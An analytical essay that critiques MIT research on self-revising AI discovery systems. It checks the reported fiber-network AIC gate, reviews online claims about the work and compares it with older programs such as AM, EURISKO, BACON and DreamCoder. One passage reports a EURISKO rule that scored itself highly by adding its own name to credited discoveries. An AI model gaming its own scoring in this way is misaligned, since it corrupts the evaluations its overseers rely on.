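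Both rows describe the same two experiments. The second design is consistent with the paper, which lists simulation and fabrication among its operations. Under that design, the discovery cost is zero because the comparison map has already replaced the placeholders with the measured forces. Information that took days to obtain in the laboratory therefore counts as if it had already been in the old database.

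Researchers who study creativity have faced a similar problem. Margaret Boden distinguished between exploring a conceptual space and transforming the rules that define it. According to *Transformational Creativity in Science* (2025), Geraint Wiggins later described transformation as exploration of a larger space, in which each point is a whole system of rules. On this view, a change of schema is a step in a search through possible schemas.

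This point has practical consequences for automated systems, because a program that revises its own models needs a language to write the revisions in. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (2026) presents a system that chooses a change to its class of models together with an experiment that could show the change is necessary. It can also report that none of the available changes is adequate. But it works within an explicit structural language that its designers specified. Its changes therefore count as discoveries if the schema is the current class of models, but as search if the schema is the whole language.

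#### Declaring the schema first

The best reply is to fix the starting point in advance. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024) likewise concludes, about Boden's distinction, that you can tell transformation from well-prepared exploration only once you have settled where the exploration begins. A research group could publish its types, operations, grammar and gate before a run, much as medical researchers register a trial before seeing the results. Afterwards, anyone with the records could list the additions to the schema, transport the old data, check that no artifact had disappeared and apply the gate again. Any two people who did this correctly would get the same answer, even if they disagreed about whether the result was interesting.

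Much of this check can be automated. *Fast Left Kan Extensions Using The Chase* (2022) computes transport with the *chase*, a database procedure that keeps adding and merging rows until the tables satisfy the schema. The chase doesn't always finish. For example, an operation that takes a contact graph and returns another can be applied to its own output, so unless an equation stops the process, transport produces infinitely many placeholders from G₁ alone. Some left Kan extensions are not computable. If the database is finite and its schema has finitely many types and operations and no loops, there are finitely many expressions and the calculation ends.

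Declaring the schema before a run answers the objection that researchers could redraw their tables afterward to turn an ordinary result into a discovery. Whether a result counts as a discovery still depends on the declared schema, just as an object's speed depends on the frame of reference. Others can check a claim of "discovery under this schema", but two groups with different schemas can't use such claims to decide which of them discovered more. The protein run lacks even this protection, because Wang and Buehler constructed the schemas for their analysis after the run.

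Learning a schema from data remains an open problem. The paper suggests drawing on scientific texts, code, equations, tool descriptions and laboratory protocols, but it is difficult to keep the learned operations scientifically meaningful. A learned schema would still reflect the choice of sources and learning method, but a group that fixed both before the run could no longer adjust the types to suit the result.

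## CategoryScienceClaw and the fiber network

CategoryScienceClaw applies the framework to the ScienceClaw platform and its public forum, Infinite, a much larger system than the protein run. It wraps the existing software, so agents still choose skills, produce artifacts and answer each other's requests as before. The new layer describes this work in categorical terms and records how the agents chose between models. Wang and Buehler demonstrate it on four small problems in mechanics. The agents run on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while deterministic code handles routine steps such as reading a table and fitting a line to it.

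### The added layer

In CategoryScienceClaw, a skill is an arrow from its input types to its output type. An open need is a "typed hole", a place in the record where an artifact of a stated type is missing. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent requesting "protein structure data for TP53 Y220C", a mutant form of a tumor-suppressor protein. Other agents can see from the type what would fill the hole, and any skill that produces that type is a candidate.

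Artifacts keep the parent lists and content hashes they had in ScienceClaw, so an auditor who has the original hash can detect a later edit. Wang and Buehler call the layer "proof-carrying" because it adds certificates and audits that check types and provenance, but these don't show whether a result is correct.

The most useful addition is the record of model selection. It contains the candidate models, including rejected ones and their status, along with the gate, the stress test and the verdict. For each mechanics run, the software exports an investigation file, a report and a graph of these decisions. The investigation file also states where the evidence came from, so a reader can tell an imported protein structure from a program-generated table.

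### Running code and plans

The software does not yet implement all of the categorical structure the paper describes, and Wang and Buehler say so at several points. For example, they write that skills "become morphism signatures", or typed arrows, but their outlook lists signatures with declared inputs, outputs, constraints and verifiers as a next step.

| Part | What runs now | What is planned |
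|---|---|---|
| Types and skills | Each artifact has a recorded type and a skill label | A schema category with checked signatures |
| Open needs | Pressure scores and matching field names suggest a skill | A formal search for an arrow that fills the gap |
| Several parents | Each artifact has a list of parents | Typed operations with several inputs |
| Public forum | Software copies results and their links into posts | A checked functor from the record to the forum |
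| New types | The run includes a regime-transition record | The platform verifies that every new type entered this way |

The running software supplies a set of artifacts and a function that gives each one a type. Wang and Buehler point out that this is already a functor on a *discrete* category, one whose only arrows are identities. Any set of labelled files meets that definition, so the functor laws impose no real constraint. The parent lists add a history of what the agents did, including steps with several inputs, but they don't specify which steps the schema would have allowed. Wang and Buehler warn that this record is weaker than a schema category enforced by software.

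A system that enforced types could reject a bad connection before it ran. *A typed language for agent coordination* (2026) describes a language that links agents through channels. Each channel carries one type of value, and the types constrain which channels can join. In CategoryScienceClaw, the ArtifactReactor still matches artifacts to skills by their field names. Wang and Buehler describe its work as the engineering counterpart of a Kan-extension problem, but say that it does not yet solve one.

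The link from the agents' record to the Infinite forum is not a certified functor either. A certified functor would guarantee that a chain of three artifacts in the record appears as the same chain on the forum. The current software copies the links without guaranteeing this. The March version of the platform posted only an artifact's identifier, type, skill, agent and parents to the forum, and the full data stayed in the agent's own files. A reader could follow the chain on the forum but needed those files to repeat a calculation.

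### Twelve fibers and a straight line

The main demonstration starts with a flat network of 12 fibers and a table of stress against strain. Strain is the fraction by which a sample stretches, and stress is the force per unit area that resists the stretching. Wang and Buehler ask whether the network's mechanics depend only on the number of fibers or also on their directions.

A fiber at angle θ has the direction n = (cos θ, sin θ). The *orientation tensor* A is the weighted average of the matrices nnᵀ:

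A = Σ w_i n_i n_iᵀ / Σ w_i

The tensor ignores which end of a fiber comes first, as it should, because fibers at 10° and 190° lie along the same line. The *order parameter* S achieves the same thing by doubling the angles:

S = √(⟨cos 2θ⟩² + ⟨sin 2θ⟩²)

S is 1 if all the fibers are parallel and 0 if they have no preferred direction. The network in this run has S = 0.673 and a main direction of 47.9°. Six fibers tilted 24° to one side of that direction and six tilted 24° to the other would give the same values. Twelve fibers with random directions would reach an S this high less than 1 per cent of the time, so the network is clearly aligned.

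Wang and Buehler also define an anisotropy ratio χ, the larger eigenvalue of A divided by the smaller. They give no value for it, but it follows from S if all the fibers have equal weight. Since cos²θ = (1 + cos 2θ)/2, sin²θ = (1 − cos 2θ)/2 and sin θ cos θ = (sin 2θ)/2, the tensor is

A = ½ [1 + c, s; s, 1 − c], where c = ⟨cos 2θ⟩ and s = ⟨sin 2θ⟩

Its eigenvalues are (1 + S)/2 and (1 − S)/2, or 0.837 and 0.163, and therefore

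χ = (1 + S)/(1 − S) = 1.673/0.327 ≈ 5.1

The mechanical model is a straight line, σ = Eε + σ₀, where σ is stress, ε is strain and E is the stiffness. The fit gives E = 119.4 kPa, so each extra 1 per cent of strain adds about 1.2 kPa of stress. Its R² is 0.999989, so the typical distance of the data from the line is only 0.3 per cent of the spread in stress. The inputs to these runs are deterministic computations, so the high R² shows that the tabulated stress is almost perfectly linear in strain, but it is not evidence about a real material.

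The gate then compares two models. M₀ is an "isotropic fiber-count descriptor", which ignores direction, and M₁ is an "orientation-tensor anisotropic stiffness surrogate". The gate accepts M₁ if AIC(M₀) − AIC(M₁) is above zero and the diagnostics pass. The difference is 123.87, so it accepts M₁ and keeps M₀ on record as the rejected alternative. Wang and Buehler conclude that orientation and stiffness together explain the mechanics better than the number of fibers does.

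The paper also lists the orientation tensor as residual, meaning that transporting the old artifacts does not supply it. But the paper's diagram of the run includes an operation that computes the tensor from the network, which was one of the old artifacts. Under the paper's definition, transport then supplies a placeholder for the tensor, so the tensor is not residual. It would be residual only if one ignored the operations and compared just the lists of types.

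### What the gate probably compared

The equation σ = Eε + σ₀ contains no orientation term, and these data could not show an effect of orientation. They come from a single network, so the orientation tensor and fiber count are the same in every row of the stress–strain table and cannot explain why stress changes from row to row.

This suggests a simple explanation for the AIC difference. The fiber count is 12 in every row, so a model that uses only fiber count has to predict the same stress each time, and its best prediction is the average. The gate would then have compared a horizontal line with a sloping one.

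The reported numbers allow a check on this. In the least-squares form of AIC, N ln(RSS/N) plus 2 for each parameter, a straight line has one more parameter than a constant, and its squared error (RSS) is 1 − R² times as large. Subtracting the two scores gives

AIC(constant) − AIC(line) = −N ln(1 − R²) − 2

With R² = 0.999989, the formula gives the following values. The ranges allow for the rounding of R² to six decimal places.

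| Data points | AIC difference | Range from rounding |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 112.2 | 111.7 to 112.6 |
| 11 | 123.6 | 123.1 to 124.1 |
| 12 | 135.0 | 134.5 to 135.6 |

The reported difference of 123.87 is consistent only with 11 data points. A table of strains from 0 to 10 per cent in steps of 1 would have 11 rows. M₁ also appears to have only one more parameter than M₀. If M₁ had both a slope and a fitted coefficient for orientation, the penalty would be 2 higher and the difference for 11 points would be between 121.1 and 122.1.

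This is an inference from the published numbers, because Wang and Buehler state neither the number of rows nor the equation for M₀. The match could be a coincidence. The ranges are about 1 unit wide and 11.4 units apart, so an unrelated number would fall inside one of them about one time in eleven.

The paper's supplement makes the inference more likely. It describes another run, on the protein structure 7T10, in which the AIC gate explicitly compares a linear fit with a constant, called the "mean-force null model". The code that calculates the two scores, on the categoryscienceclaw-mechanics branch of the project's public repository, could settle what M₀ predicts and whether the orientation tensor enters M₁.

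A small-sample correction would not change the conclusion. Course notes from the University of Northern British Columbia recommend a corrected AIC when there are fewer than 40 data points per parameter. For 11 points, the correction in *akaike_info_criterion_lsq*, a function in the astronomy software library Astropy, would lower the AIC difference by about 1.1, to 122.8. However, comparing M₁ with a constant is a weak test. With 11 points, a slope beats a constant even if it explains only 17 per cent of the variation in stress, so almost any material that resists stretching would pass this part of the gate.

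A fairer version of M₀ would let stress rise with strain. Suppose each fiber contributes equally to the stiffness:

σ = 12kε + σ₀

The best value of k is 119.4/12 = 9.95 kPa per fiber. This model ignores orientation but gives the same line as M₁ with the same number of fitted parameters, so the AIC difference is zero, and the data give no reason to prefer an orientation model over a fiber-count model. In this table, stress rises almost linearly with strain.

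Wang and Buehler also record a perturbation stress test, but they don't explain what it changed or what result would have counted against M₁. Changing the strains or adding noise would test the straight line, but testing the role of orientation would require changing the fibers' directions and recalculating the stress.

### A test that could detect orientation

A real test needs many networks, with one stiffness measurement for each. Fiber count and orientation should vary independently across the networks. If networks with more fibers were also more aligned, researchers could not separate the two effects.

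The comparison would then be between these models:

- M₀: E = a + b · (fiber count)
- M₁: E = a + b · (fiber count) + c · (dᵀAd)

The direction of pulling is d, and dᵀAd measures how strongly the fibers line up with it. In the 12-fiber network, dᵀAd is 0.837 along the main direction and 0.163 across it. Both models predict a stiffness for each network, and the only difference between the models is orientation. If the gate accepted M₁ and M₁ also predicted the stiffness of new networks better than M₀, the claim would have good support.

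A smaller version of the test would need only the existing network, pulled first along 47.9° and then at right angles to that direction. The fiber count is 12 both times, so a large difference in stiffness would have to come from how the fibers are arranged. This would test the right variable, though one network can't establish a general law.

Such tests are worth doing because the orientation model could fail them. Suppose each fiber stretches in step with the sheet around it and resists only stretching along its length. If the sides of the sheet stay fixed, a fiber at angle φ to the pull contributes stiffness in proportion to cos⁴φ. With six fibers tilted 24° to each side of the main direction, the network is about 26 times as stiff along that direction as across it. With ten fibers along the main direction and two across it, S is almost the same, at 0.667, but the stiffness ratio is only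 5. The orientation tensor hardly distinguishes these networks, so a good model might need more detail about the fiber directions.

Real fibers often don't move with the material around them, which *Physics-Informed Graph Neural Networks for Predicting Deformation in Disordered Fibrous Materials* (2026) gives as one reason fiber networks are hard to model. Its system predicts deformation and stress–strain curves for flat networks, and experiments on 3D-printed networks show consistent deformation patterns. Similar experiments would extend the MIT test beyond simulation.

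Scale is another limit of the MIT example. *SDSC Resources Enable Breakthrough in Fiber Network Materials Research* (Navamshan and Bruch, 2025) shows networks of 500 to 5,000 fibers from a study of how small particles stiffen such materials. In a network of 12, one fiber can noticeably change the result. Larger sets should not be hard to generate, since Fudan University's *FiberNet v4* is an open toolkit that creates fiber networks from chosen parameters and simulates their mechanics.

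### The other mechanics runs

In the 7T10 run, the agents examined where contacts are concentrated in a protein structure and how much force it takes to stretch the molecule. The force data come from an imported computational surrogate. The agents identified six contact hotspots, and the linear fit gave a stiffness of 253 pN/nm with an R² of 0.943. Wang and Buehler say the result supports "contact-localized tensile mechanics" for this surrogate and is not a measured stiffness. However, the stated gate compares a line with a constant, so it shows that force rises with extension but does not test whether the hotspots are responsible.

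The mechanobiology run, which covers 12 paths through which a cell can transmit force from its attachments to its internal skeleton, has a more relevant rival model. The rejected model predicts the load from adhesion alone and has an R² of 0.40. The accepted model adds the coupling to the skeleton, displacement and path length. The supplement doesn't give the accepted model's R², so the improvement is hard to judge. If each path is one data point, adding three irrelevant variables to the rejected model would raise its R² to about 0.58 on average because there are so few points, and the accepted model would need an R² above about 0.64 to score better on AIC.

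In the membrane run, the old description records only the membrane's curvature. The accepted model adds a Helfrich-style bending energy, which increases with the square of the curvature. The reported root-mean-square curvature is 0.1547 per micrometer, and the mean energy is 0.2394 k_BT per square micrometer, where k_BT is the unit of thermal energy. To the precision given, the energy value is 10 times the square of the curvature value, so the energy comes directly from the curvature and a chosen constant.

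This run adds a new type of quantity, so it fits the paper's description of a regime transition better than the line fits do. However, the supplement mentions no measured energies to check the formula against. The gate accepts the energy model because the model can express something that curvature alone can't.

Wang and Buehler write that labelling the origin of the evidence allows an audit "without turning the example cases into empirical validation claims". But an outside catalogue entry, Scripps AI Enablement's *CategoryScienceClaw*, describes the fiber-network example under the heading "Validation".

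### The case for an audit tool

The weakness of the fiber-network claim is also a reason to keep records like these. A conventional figure might have shown the aligned fibers beside a nearly perfect stress–strain line, with the conclusion that orientation determines stiffness. CategoryScienceClaw records which model was rejected, the acceptance rule and the score, so readers can work out what the gate probably compared.

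Keeping rejected models also shows how many the agents tried. If the software saves every candidate, a reader can allow for the chance that the best of them fits well by luck. Most research papers report only the successful models.

An auditor could use the record to check the fiber-network claim directly. The diagram of the run lists the orientation tensor as an input to the AIC gate, but a parent link shows only that the software passed the tensor to the gate. The auditor could substitute the tensor of a different network, keep the stress–strain table unchanged and run the gate again. If the difference stayed at 123.87, orientation had no effect on the score. The software could run this test on every variable named in a claim and attach the result to the certificate.

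Gates also need to compare a new model with strong alternatives. *ScienceClaw* (2026) describes an unrelated system from October 2026 that accepts a method only if it beats a reference predictor by a stated margin. The system also checks for errors that a good score can hide, such as wrong units, and removes tool outputs that would reveal the answer. In the fiber-network run, the natural reference predictor is the fiber-count model with a slope, and M₁ could not have beaten it on this table.

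Wang and Buehler report no comparison with plain ScienceClaw that would show whether the layer helps scientists find mistakes. *Dr. Claw* (2026) tests another record-keeping system by giving a coding agent open-ended research goals with and without the system, and counting how many of 21 expected elements the output contains. The system slows the agent down, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the system's parts. A more direct test for CategoryScienceClaw would give reviewers analyses with known errors, half with the full record and half with only the final report, and count how many errors they find in each half.

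## The claims made on X in June 2026, checked against the paper

Buehler's post of 5 June included claims that went beyond the preprint it announced. He wrote that the AI perceives the need for a conceptual shift "without intervention" and discovers the vocabulary it reasons in. He also presented novelty as objective, treated the problem of evaluating open-ended systems as solved, and wrote that this was happening "for the first time". The post had about 27,000 views in an early snapshot.

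### Reactions

Most of the early responses were brief. Dan Roy, who works on machine learning at the University of Toronto, joked about category theory. Carlos Perez and Rohan Paul, who both write about AI for a wide audience, approved of the work. Paul said most AI systems for science search inside a fixed setup even when the science needs a new kind of variable or test. This fairly describes why Wang and Buehler wrote the paper, but it isn't evidence that their systems do better.

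Elvis Saravia, who founded the AI education group DAIR.AI and posts as omarsar0, stressed compression over accuracy. That matches the protein run, where the gate kept accepting revisions while R² fell. But under an MDL gate, better fit also counts as compression, and it accounts for most of the bits saved at each of the last two revisions.

Saravia's academy also published a summary page, *Self-Revising Discovery Systems*, which describes a system that detects when its regime should change and revises it autonomously. The page presents the 25 acceptances out of 388 proposals as a sign of strictness, but a low acceptance rate can also mean that the proposals were poor. The count is right, though most of the 25 were small edits to a formula, and the paper identifies only three changes of regime in the run.

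The gentic.news article *MIT Paper Formalizes Self-Revising AI Scientists That Can Change Their Own Language*, which was AI-generated and drew on Paul's post, wrongly states that the paper has no implementation and no experimental results. Wang and Buehler describe two working systems in the abstract, and the paper gives the number of residues, the fitted constants and the gate's decisions for the protein run. The article is right that the paper includes no benchmark comparison with other AI scientists.

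Tarry Singh, who runs an AI advisory firm, wrote the longest favorable response, *Your AI Doesn't Discover Anything. Here's the Math That Proves It* (2026). He warns that the MIT paper is a preprint with narrow cases. He values it mainly as a checklist for people who build agents that have to pass an audit. These builders often can't tell whether a step changed a model or just overwrote a number.

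His title goes too far, though. Singh argues that a bigger model may never change its vocabulary, and offers the Kan obstruction as the proof. That result shows only that old records add nothing to a new table when no operation leads to it from the old tables, and it doesn't involve model size. The obstruction also doesn't apply to the paper's main example because, by Singh's own account, the product in the final protein law is reachable from two old quantities once the regime allows multiplying them.

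The sharpest objections came from an unsigned note in a personal knowledge base, *Ingest* (2026), whose author worked from a condensed summary of the paper. The author questions whether the category theory explains anything or only names it, since an MDL gate works without it. This is correct for the protein law, where the gate compared bit counts and Wang and Buehler added the schemas afterward. The author also asks for a comparison with an ordinary typed knowledge graph, which nobody has made, but does find the Kan obstruction useful as a warning to database designers that a new type with no links to the existing ones inherits nothing from them.

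*Ingest* also asks whether a change of regime that passes the gate is a discovery or just a search through a larger space of schemas. Wiggins's account of creativity raises the same difficulty.

There was little discussion elsewhere. A Hacker News link to the paper's abstract had one point and no comments in a copy of the page from 7 June, and the paper's Hugging Face page had no comments a week later. The most specific criticism in the research literature is in *Auditing Discovery Claims* and *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, which both limit what a residual can show. No detailed critique by a well-known category theorist or philosopher of science has turned up, nor has a revised preprint, a journal version, an independent replication or a reply from Wang and Buehler.

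### Autonomy, vocabulary, evaluation and novelty

Software handled the revisions in the protein run, but no part of the system tested whether the vocabulary was adequate. If the gate had rejected all 144 proposals in the last stage, the rejections alone would not have shown whether the Builder needed a new quantity or just a better search. Wang and Buehler identified the changes of vocabulary when they analysed the run later. "Without intervention" therefore reasonably describes how the formula changed, but not how anyone recognised a change of regime.

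The claim that the AI discovers its own vocabulary is weaker still. Compliance and the slowest mode both come from the Gaussian Network Model, and Singh notes that modes were in the schema from the start. The last revision added the product of the two. Multiplication wasn't new by then either, since Singh's table of the transitions lists a "boundary product" among the changes at the first revision. The agents also run on GPT-5.5, a language model that could already write down a product of two features. The Builder found a useful combination of known quantities, which is a real result but a smaller one than Buehler suggests in his post.

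An open-ended system is hard to evaluate because it is supposed to keep producing new things, so no fixed test can measure how well it is doing. Builder/Breaker sensibly handles one part of this problem by refitting both formulas to the same data, which keeps each comparison fair as the test changes. The evaluation problem is still open, though, because the goal is always to predict normalised B-factors, and the number of bits a formula saves doesn't show whether B-factors were worth predicting or whether a result about proteins matters more than one about fibers.

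The abstract's claim about novelty is more cautious than the post's. Wang and Buehler write only that their framework separates retrieval, search and discovery "without subjective novelty", and this holds only relative to a declared schema. Several summaries also simplified the definition. For example, gentic.news defines novelty as whatever the previous schema could not express, but the paper's definition also includes new data of a familiar kind.

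### "For the first time"

The abstract contains no claim to be first. For fifty years, computer scientists have been writing programs that form their own concepts, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) gives a short history of them. Ross King built Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them in a laboratory. In August 2026, two months after Buehler's post, he still described it as unresolved how a machine can transform its own representational language. The earlier programs were partial solutions, and some went further than the protein run.

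#### AM and EURISKO

Douglas Lenat's program AM, which he finished at Stanford in 1976, started with about a hundred concepts from set theory and some 250 rules for developing them. Each concept was a record with slots for its definition, examples and related concepts. One rule was to look at the inputs for which an interesting function gives extreme results. When AM applied this rule to the function that lists a number's divisors, it collected numbers with very few divisors. Those with exactly two are the primes, and those with exactly three are the squares of primes. AM stored the primes as a new concept and used them in later conjectures, including the conjecture that every number above 1 factors into primes in only one way.

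In Wang and Buehler's terms, AM had created a type and filled it with artifacts, but it lacked a good gate. It kept concepts that scored well for "interestingness" under rules Lenat had written, and it could not prove its conjectures. Lenat and John Seely Brown later attributed much of its success to the programming language Lisp. AM's definitions were short Lisp programs, and a small change to one often gives something a mathematician would recognise. AM's success therefore depended partly on its designer's choice of notation, much as results in the MIT framework depend partly on the choice of schema.

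AM's rules never changed, and they became less useful as its concepts moved further from set theory. Lenat's next program, EURISKO, stored its rules in the same form as its concepts, so it could revise the rules too. Revising the rules alters how the system generates and ranks its ideas, which goes beyond adding a type. Lenat used EURISKO to design fleets for a space-combat game and won the national tournament in 1981 and 1982. He guided the program closely and gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the first win.

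One of the rules EURISKO wrote soon had almost the highest possible score. Lenat found that the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared. The Builder can't do this because it can't edit the gate or how the gate counts bits.

#### BACON

BACON, which Patrick Langley began in the late 1970s and developed with Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Żytkow, looks for laws in tables of numbers. If two quantities rise together, it calculates their ratio, and if one rises as the other falls, it calculates their product. The table shows how these rules lead to Kepler's third law for three idealised planets, where D is a planet's distance from the sun and P is the time it takes to complete an orbit.

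| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

D and P rise together, so BACON divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies them and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies these too and gets D³/P², which is constant. Each new column is a quantity the table did not have before, but it is also a formula in the old columns. The Builder reached the final protein law by the same kind of step. It multiplied two existing quantities and kept the product because it helped to describe the data.

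King considers BACON important for its account of how a scientist might form such laws, not for the laws themselves, which were already known. The people who prepared the tables had also picked the relevant variables. Builder/Breaker has an advantage here because nobody gave it the answer in advance.

A 1980 version, BACON.4, could do something more ambitious. It could invent a property for objects that the data identify only by name. Suppose the data give the current for three wires, each connected first to battery A and then to battery B:

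| Wire | Current with A | Invented property | Current with B | Current with B ÷ property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Y | 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 10 | 2 |

The program assigns each wire a number equal to its current with battery A. This step is trivial because it would work for any three currents. With battery B, the ratio of current to assigned number could have differed from wire to wire, but it is 2 for all three, so the number describes the wire whichever battery is attached. Physicists call this number conductance, and the ratio is battery B's voltage relative to A's. BACON.4 had added a column to the table of wires and checked it against evidence that could have counted against it. That is very close to what Wang and Buehler mean by discovery, and arguably a clearer case than the protein law.

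#### Predicate invention

In logic programming, a program consists of rules about relations, or *predicates*, such as "X is the mother of Y". In 1988, Stephen Muggleton and Wray Buntine introduced Cigol, a system that could invent predicates. They wanted to free learning programs from the vocabulary a teacher supplies. Buehler described much the same ambition in 2026.

Suppose a program knows only "mother" and "father" and has to define "grandparent". It needs four rules, one each for the mother's mother, the mother's father, the father's mother and the father's father. With an invented predicate p, three shorter rules are enough:

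- p(X, Y) if mother(X, Y)
- p(X, Y) if father(X, Y)
- grandparent(X, Y) if p(X, Z) and p(Z, Y)

The four original rules contain twelve mentions of a relation, and the three new ones contain seven. The invented predicate is "parent", and it is worth having because it shortens the whole theory, which is the criterion an MDL gate uses. Cigol relied on a human teacher to name each new predicate and confirm its generalisations. Later systems, such as Metagol in the 2010s, invented predicates without a teacher, although their designers supplied templates for the rules.

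"Parent" only abbreviates "mother or father", but other invented predicates can do more. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1952 that adding predicates can give a finite set of axioms to a theory that has none in its original vocabulary, but the protein run produced nothing similar.

#### DreamCoder

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere developed around 2020, learns to write programs by repeating three steps. First, it searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, using a neural network to guide the search. Then it looks for pieces that recur in the solutions and adds one to its library of functions if this reduces the combined length of the library and the solutions. Finally, it trains the network on the solutions and on random programs written with the new library.

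One set of DreamCoder's tasks was 60 formulas from physics cheat sheets. It started with general-purpose programming functions and built vector operations such as the inner product. From these it made a general inverse-square law, which it used for both gravity and electric force. It also rewrote its old solutions using the new functions, which was its way of carrying earlier results into a revised vocabulary.

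You can always expand a DreamCoder function into the primitives it came from, so the library does not increase what the system can express, but it does change which solutions the system can find. With 20 primitives, there are about 10 trillion possible sequences of ten steps. If three learned functions reduce the solution to three steps, there are only 23³, or 12,167, sequences to try. This matters for Wang and Buehler's sharp distinction between search and discovery, because naming an old combination can make it practical for a computer to find a solution that it could already express.

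#### What the MIT work has that they lacked

The protein law is not the first of its kind by any reasonable standard. If a new concept counts only when the old vocabulary could not express it, the law's product of softness and movement fails, as do DreamCoder's functions and BACON's D³/P². If a new combination counts when it simplifies the account of the data, the protein law passes, but so do BACON's quantities, Cigol's predicates and DreamCoder's functions.

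The MIT systems do have features that these programs lacked. The Breaker looks for proteins on which the current formula is likely to fail, while BACON worked on the tables it received and DreamCoder on a fixed set of tasks. King's Adam is a precedent even for this, since it chose and ran experiments to separate competing hypotheses, though it stated those hypotheses in a fixed logical language. Language models also give the Builder access to much of published science, whereas Lenat had to write 250 rules by hand.

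The clearest difference is that Wang and Buehler's definition covers datasets, models, tools and claims together, while AM's concepts, BACON's quantities and DreamCoder's functions each belong to a single kind of representation. The definition also requires an explicit account of where each old artifact went. CategoryScienceClaw keeps rejected models too, though its software doesn't yet enforce most of the categorical structure. Buehler's claim on X would be much easier to defend if he had said only that this was the first definition of verified changes of vocabulary in this way for a whole system of research agents. Some of the credit would still belong to Spivak, who had already worked out how to move a scientist's old data into a new schema.

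## Other ways of telling discovery from search

Several other groups published accounts in 2025 and 2026 of what an AI system must do to go beyond search, and their criteria differ. Two examples show where these accounts disagree with the MIT definition: general relativity, Albert Einstein's 1915 theory that replaced the force of gravity with the curvature of spacetime, and a recent mathematical result from an OpenAI model.

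In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n, so that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, it eventually stays below n^1.01. To refute this, you need an exponent above 1 and ever larger sets of points with more unit distances than that power of n. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by combining techniques from two fields of mathematics, according to Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*

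Under the MIT definition, general relativity is a discovery if the schema gives curvature its own type. The disproof is search, because it adds a proof to a body of mathematics that already had a place for it, unless the model needed new definitions on the way. (The disproof would pass only under the definition's second clause, which also admits any downloaded file.)

### Surprise

Wang and Buehler wanted to separate discovery from search without relying on anyone's sense of novelty. The approach they turned away from has a precise version in *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a system from the Allen Institute for AI that looks for unexpected findings in datasets. It asks a language model many times whether a hypothesis is true, runs an experiment, and asks again with the result in view. The change in the answers is the *Bayesian surprise*. If belief is a single probability that moves from p to q, the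 surprise in bits is

q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A move from 30 to 90 per cent scores 1.15 bits, while one from 80 to 90 per cent scores only 0.05. The system uses this score to decide which lines of inquiry to follow. On 21 datasets, the number of surprising results it found was 5 to 29 per cent higher than for rival search methods with the same budget. About two thirds of its findings also surprised experts in the field, so the score is a fair but imperfect guide to what experts find surprising.

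The score depends on who holds the beliefs. A model trained on modern textbooks already accepts general relativity, so evidence for the theory would score very low, whereas it would have scored high for most physicists in 1915. Beliefs should also change during a long investigation, and *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem.

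Bayesian surprise reverses the MIT verdict on the Erdős conjecture. If mathematicians gave the conjecture a 10 per cent chance of being false, a conclusive disproof scores 3.3 bits, which is very high. If they had instead been 99 per cent sure it was true and the model had proved it, the score would have been 0.01 bits, even though the problem had been open for 80 years. Mathematicians value a proof for more than the change in their confidence, but Bayesian surprise measures only that change.

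### Detecting that an old theory no longer fits

Neither surprise nor the MIT residual shows that the old vocabulary was inadequate. Olivieri and Hernández (2026) address this by asking whether a theory that works under familiar conditions can be adjusted to work under new ones, which they call a *deformation*, or needs a new constraint, quantity or kind of law, which they call an *extension*. Their paper, *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents*, uses sheaf theory, the mathematics of when local descriptions fit together into one global description.

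Their main example is the addition of velocities. In Galileo's physics, a passenger who walks at speed v on a train moving at speed u has the speed u + v relative to the ground. In special relativity the speed is (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²), where c is the speed of light. If both speeds are a tenth of the speed of light, Galileo's rule gives 0.2c and the relativistic rule gives 0.198c, so Galileo's is nearly right. If both are nine tenths, the rules give 1.8c and 0.994c.

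The method scores each candidate formula in four steps:

1. Fit the formula to the low-speed data, and separately to the high-speed data.
2. Compare the predictions of the two fitted versions at intermediate speeds. Their disagreement is the *gluing* error, G.
3. Fit the formula to all the data together. Measure the errors at low, intermediate and high speeds (R_s, R_o and R_t), and add penalties if the formula breaks a known constraint (C) or fails to reproduce the old law at low speeds (P).
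4. Add a charge for any change to the theory, with a higher charge for an extension than for a deformation.

The total is the *obstruction*, and the candidate with the lowest total wins:

Obs = R_s + R_o + 1.5R_t + 1.5G + 2C + 1.5P + 0.25 · Cost

The scores for three historical extensions are as follows.

| Change | Old law | A wrong repair | Intended extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galilean to relativistic velocities | 3.870 | 0.771 | 0.401 |
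| Newtonian to relativistic energy | 11.315 | 6.894 | 0.389 |
| Classical to Planck's radiation law | 10.334 | 4.742 | 0.990 |

The full benchmark has 30 cases, half of which need only a deformation. The method picked the intended candidate in 27 cases, compared with about 8 expected from random guessing, and chose correctly between deformation and extension in all 30. On data not used for scoring, the chosen candidates had an average normalised error of 0.045, compared with 0.982 for the unchanged laws.

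The sheaf theory contributes less to this result than the headline suggests. A score based only on the error under the new conditions found as many intended candidates as the full method, 27, but got the type of change right in 27 cases rather than 30. Adding the gluing term, which gives the method its name, reduced the number of intended candidates found from 29 to 27 and raised the number of correct types from 29 to 30. Differences this small mean little in 30 cases.

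The results also depend on the penalty for new language. Extensions carry a penalty of about 1.6, which adds 0.4 to the obstruction and accounts for nearly all of the relativistic formula's score of 0.401. Based on the published figures, the wrong polynomial repair would score better than the relativistic formula if this penalty were about two and a half times as large. Olivieri and Hernández tested other weights and found that the results were most sensitive to the weight on this penalty.

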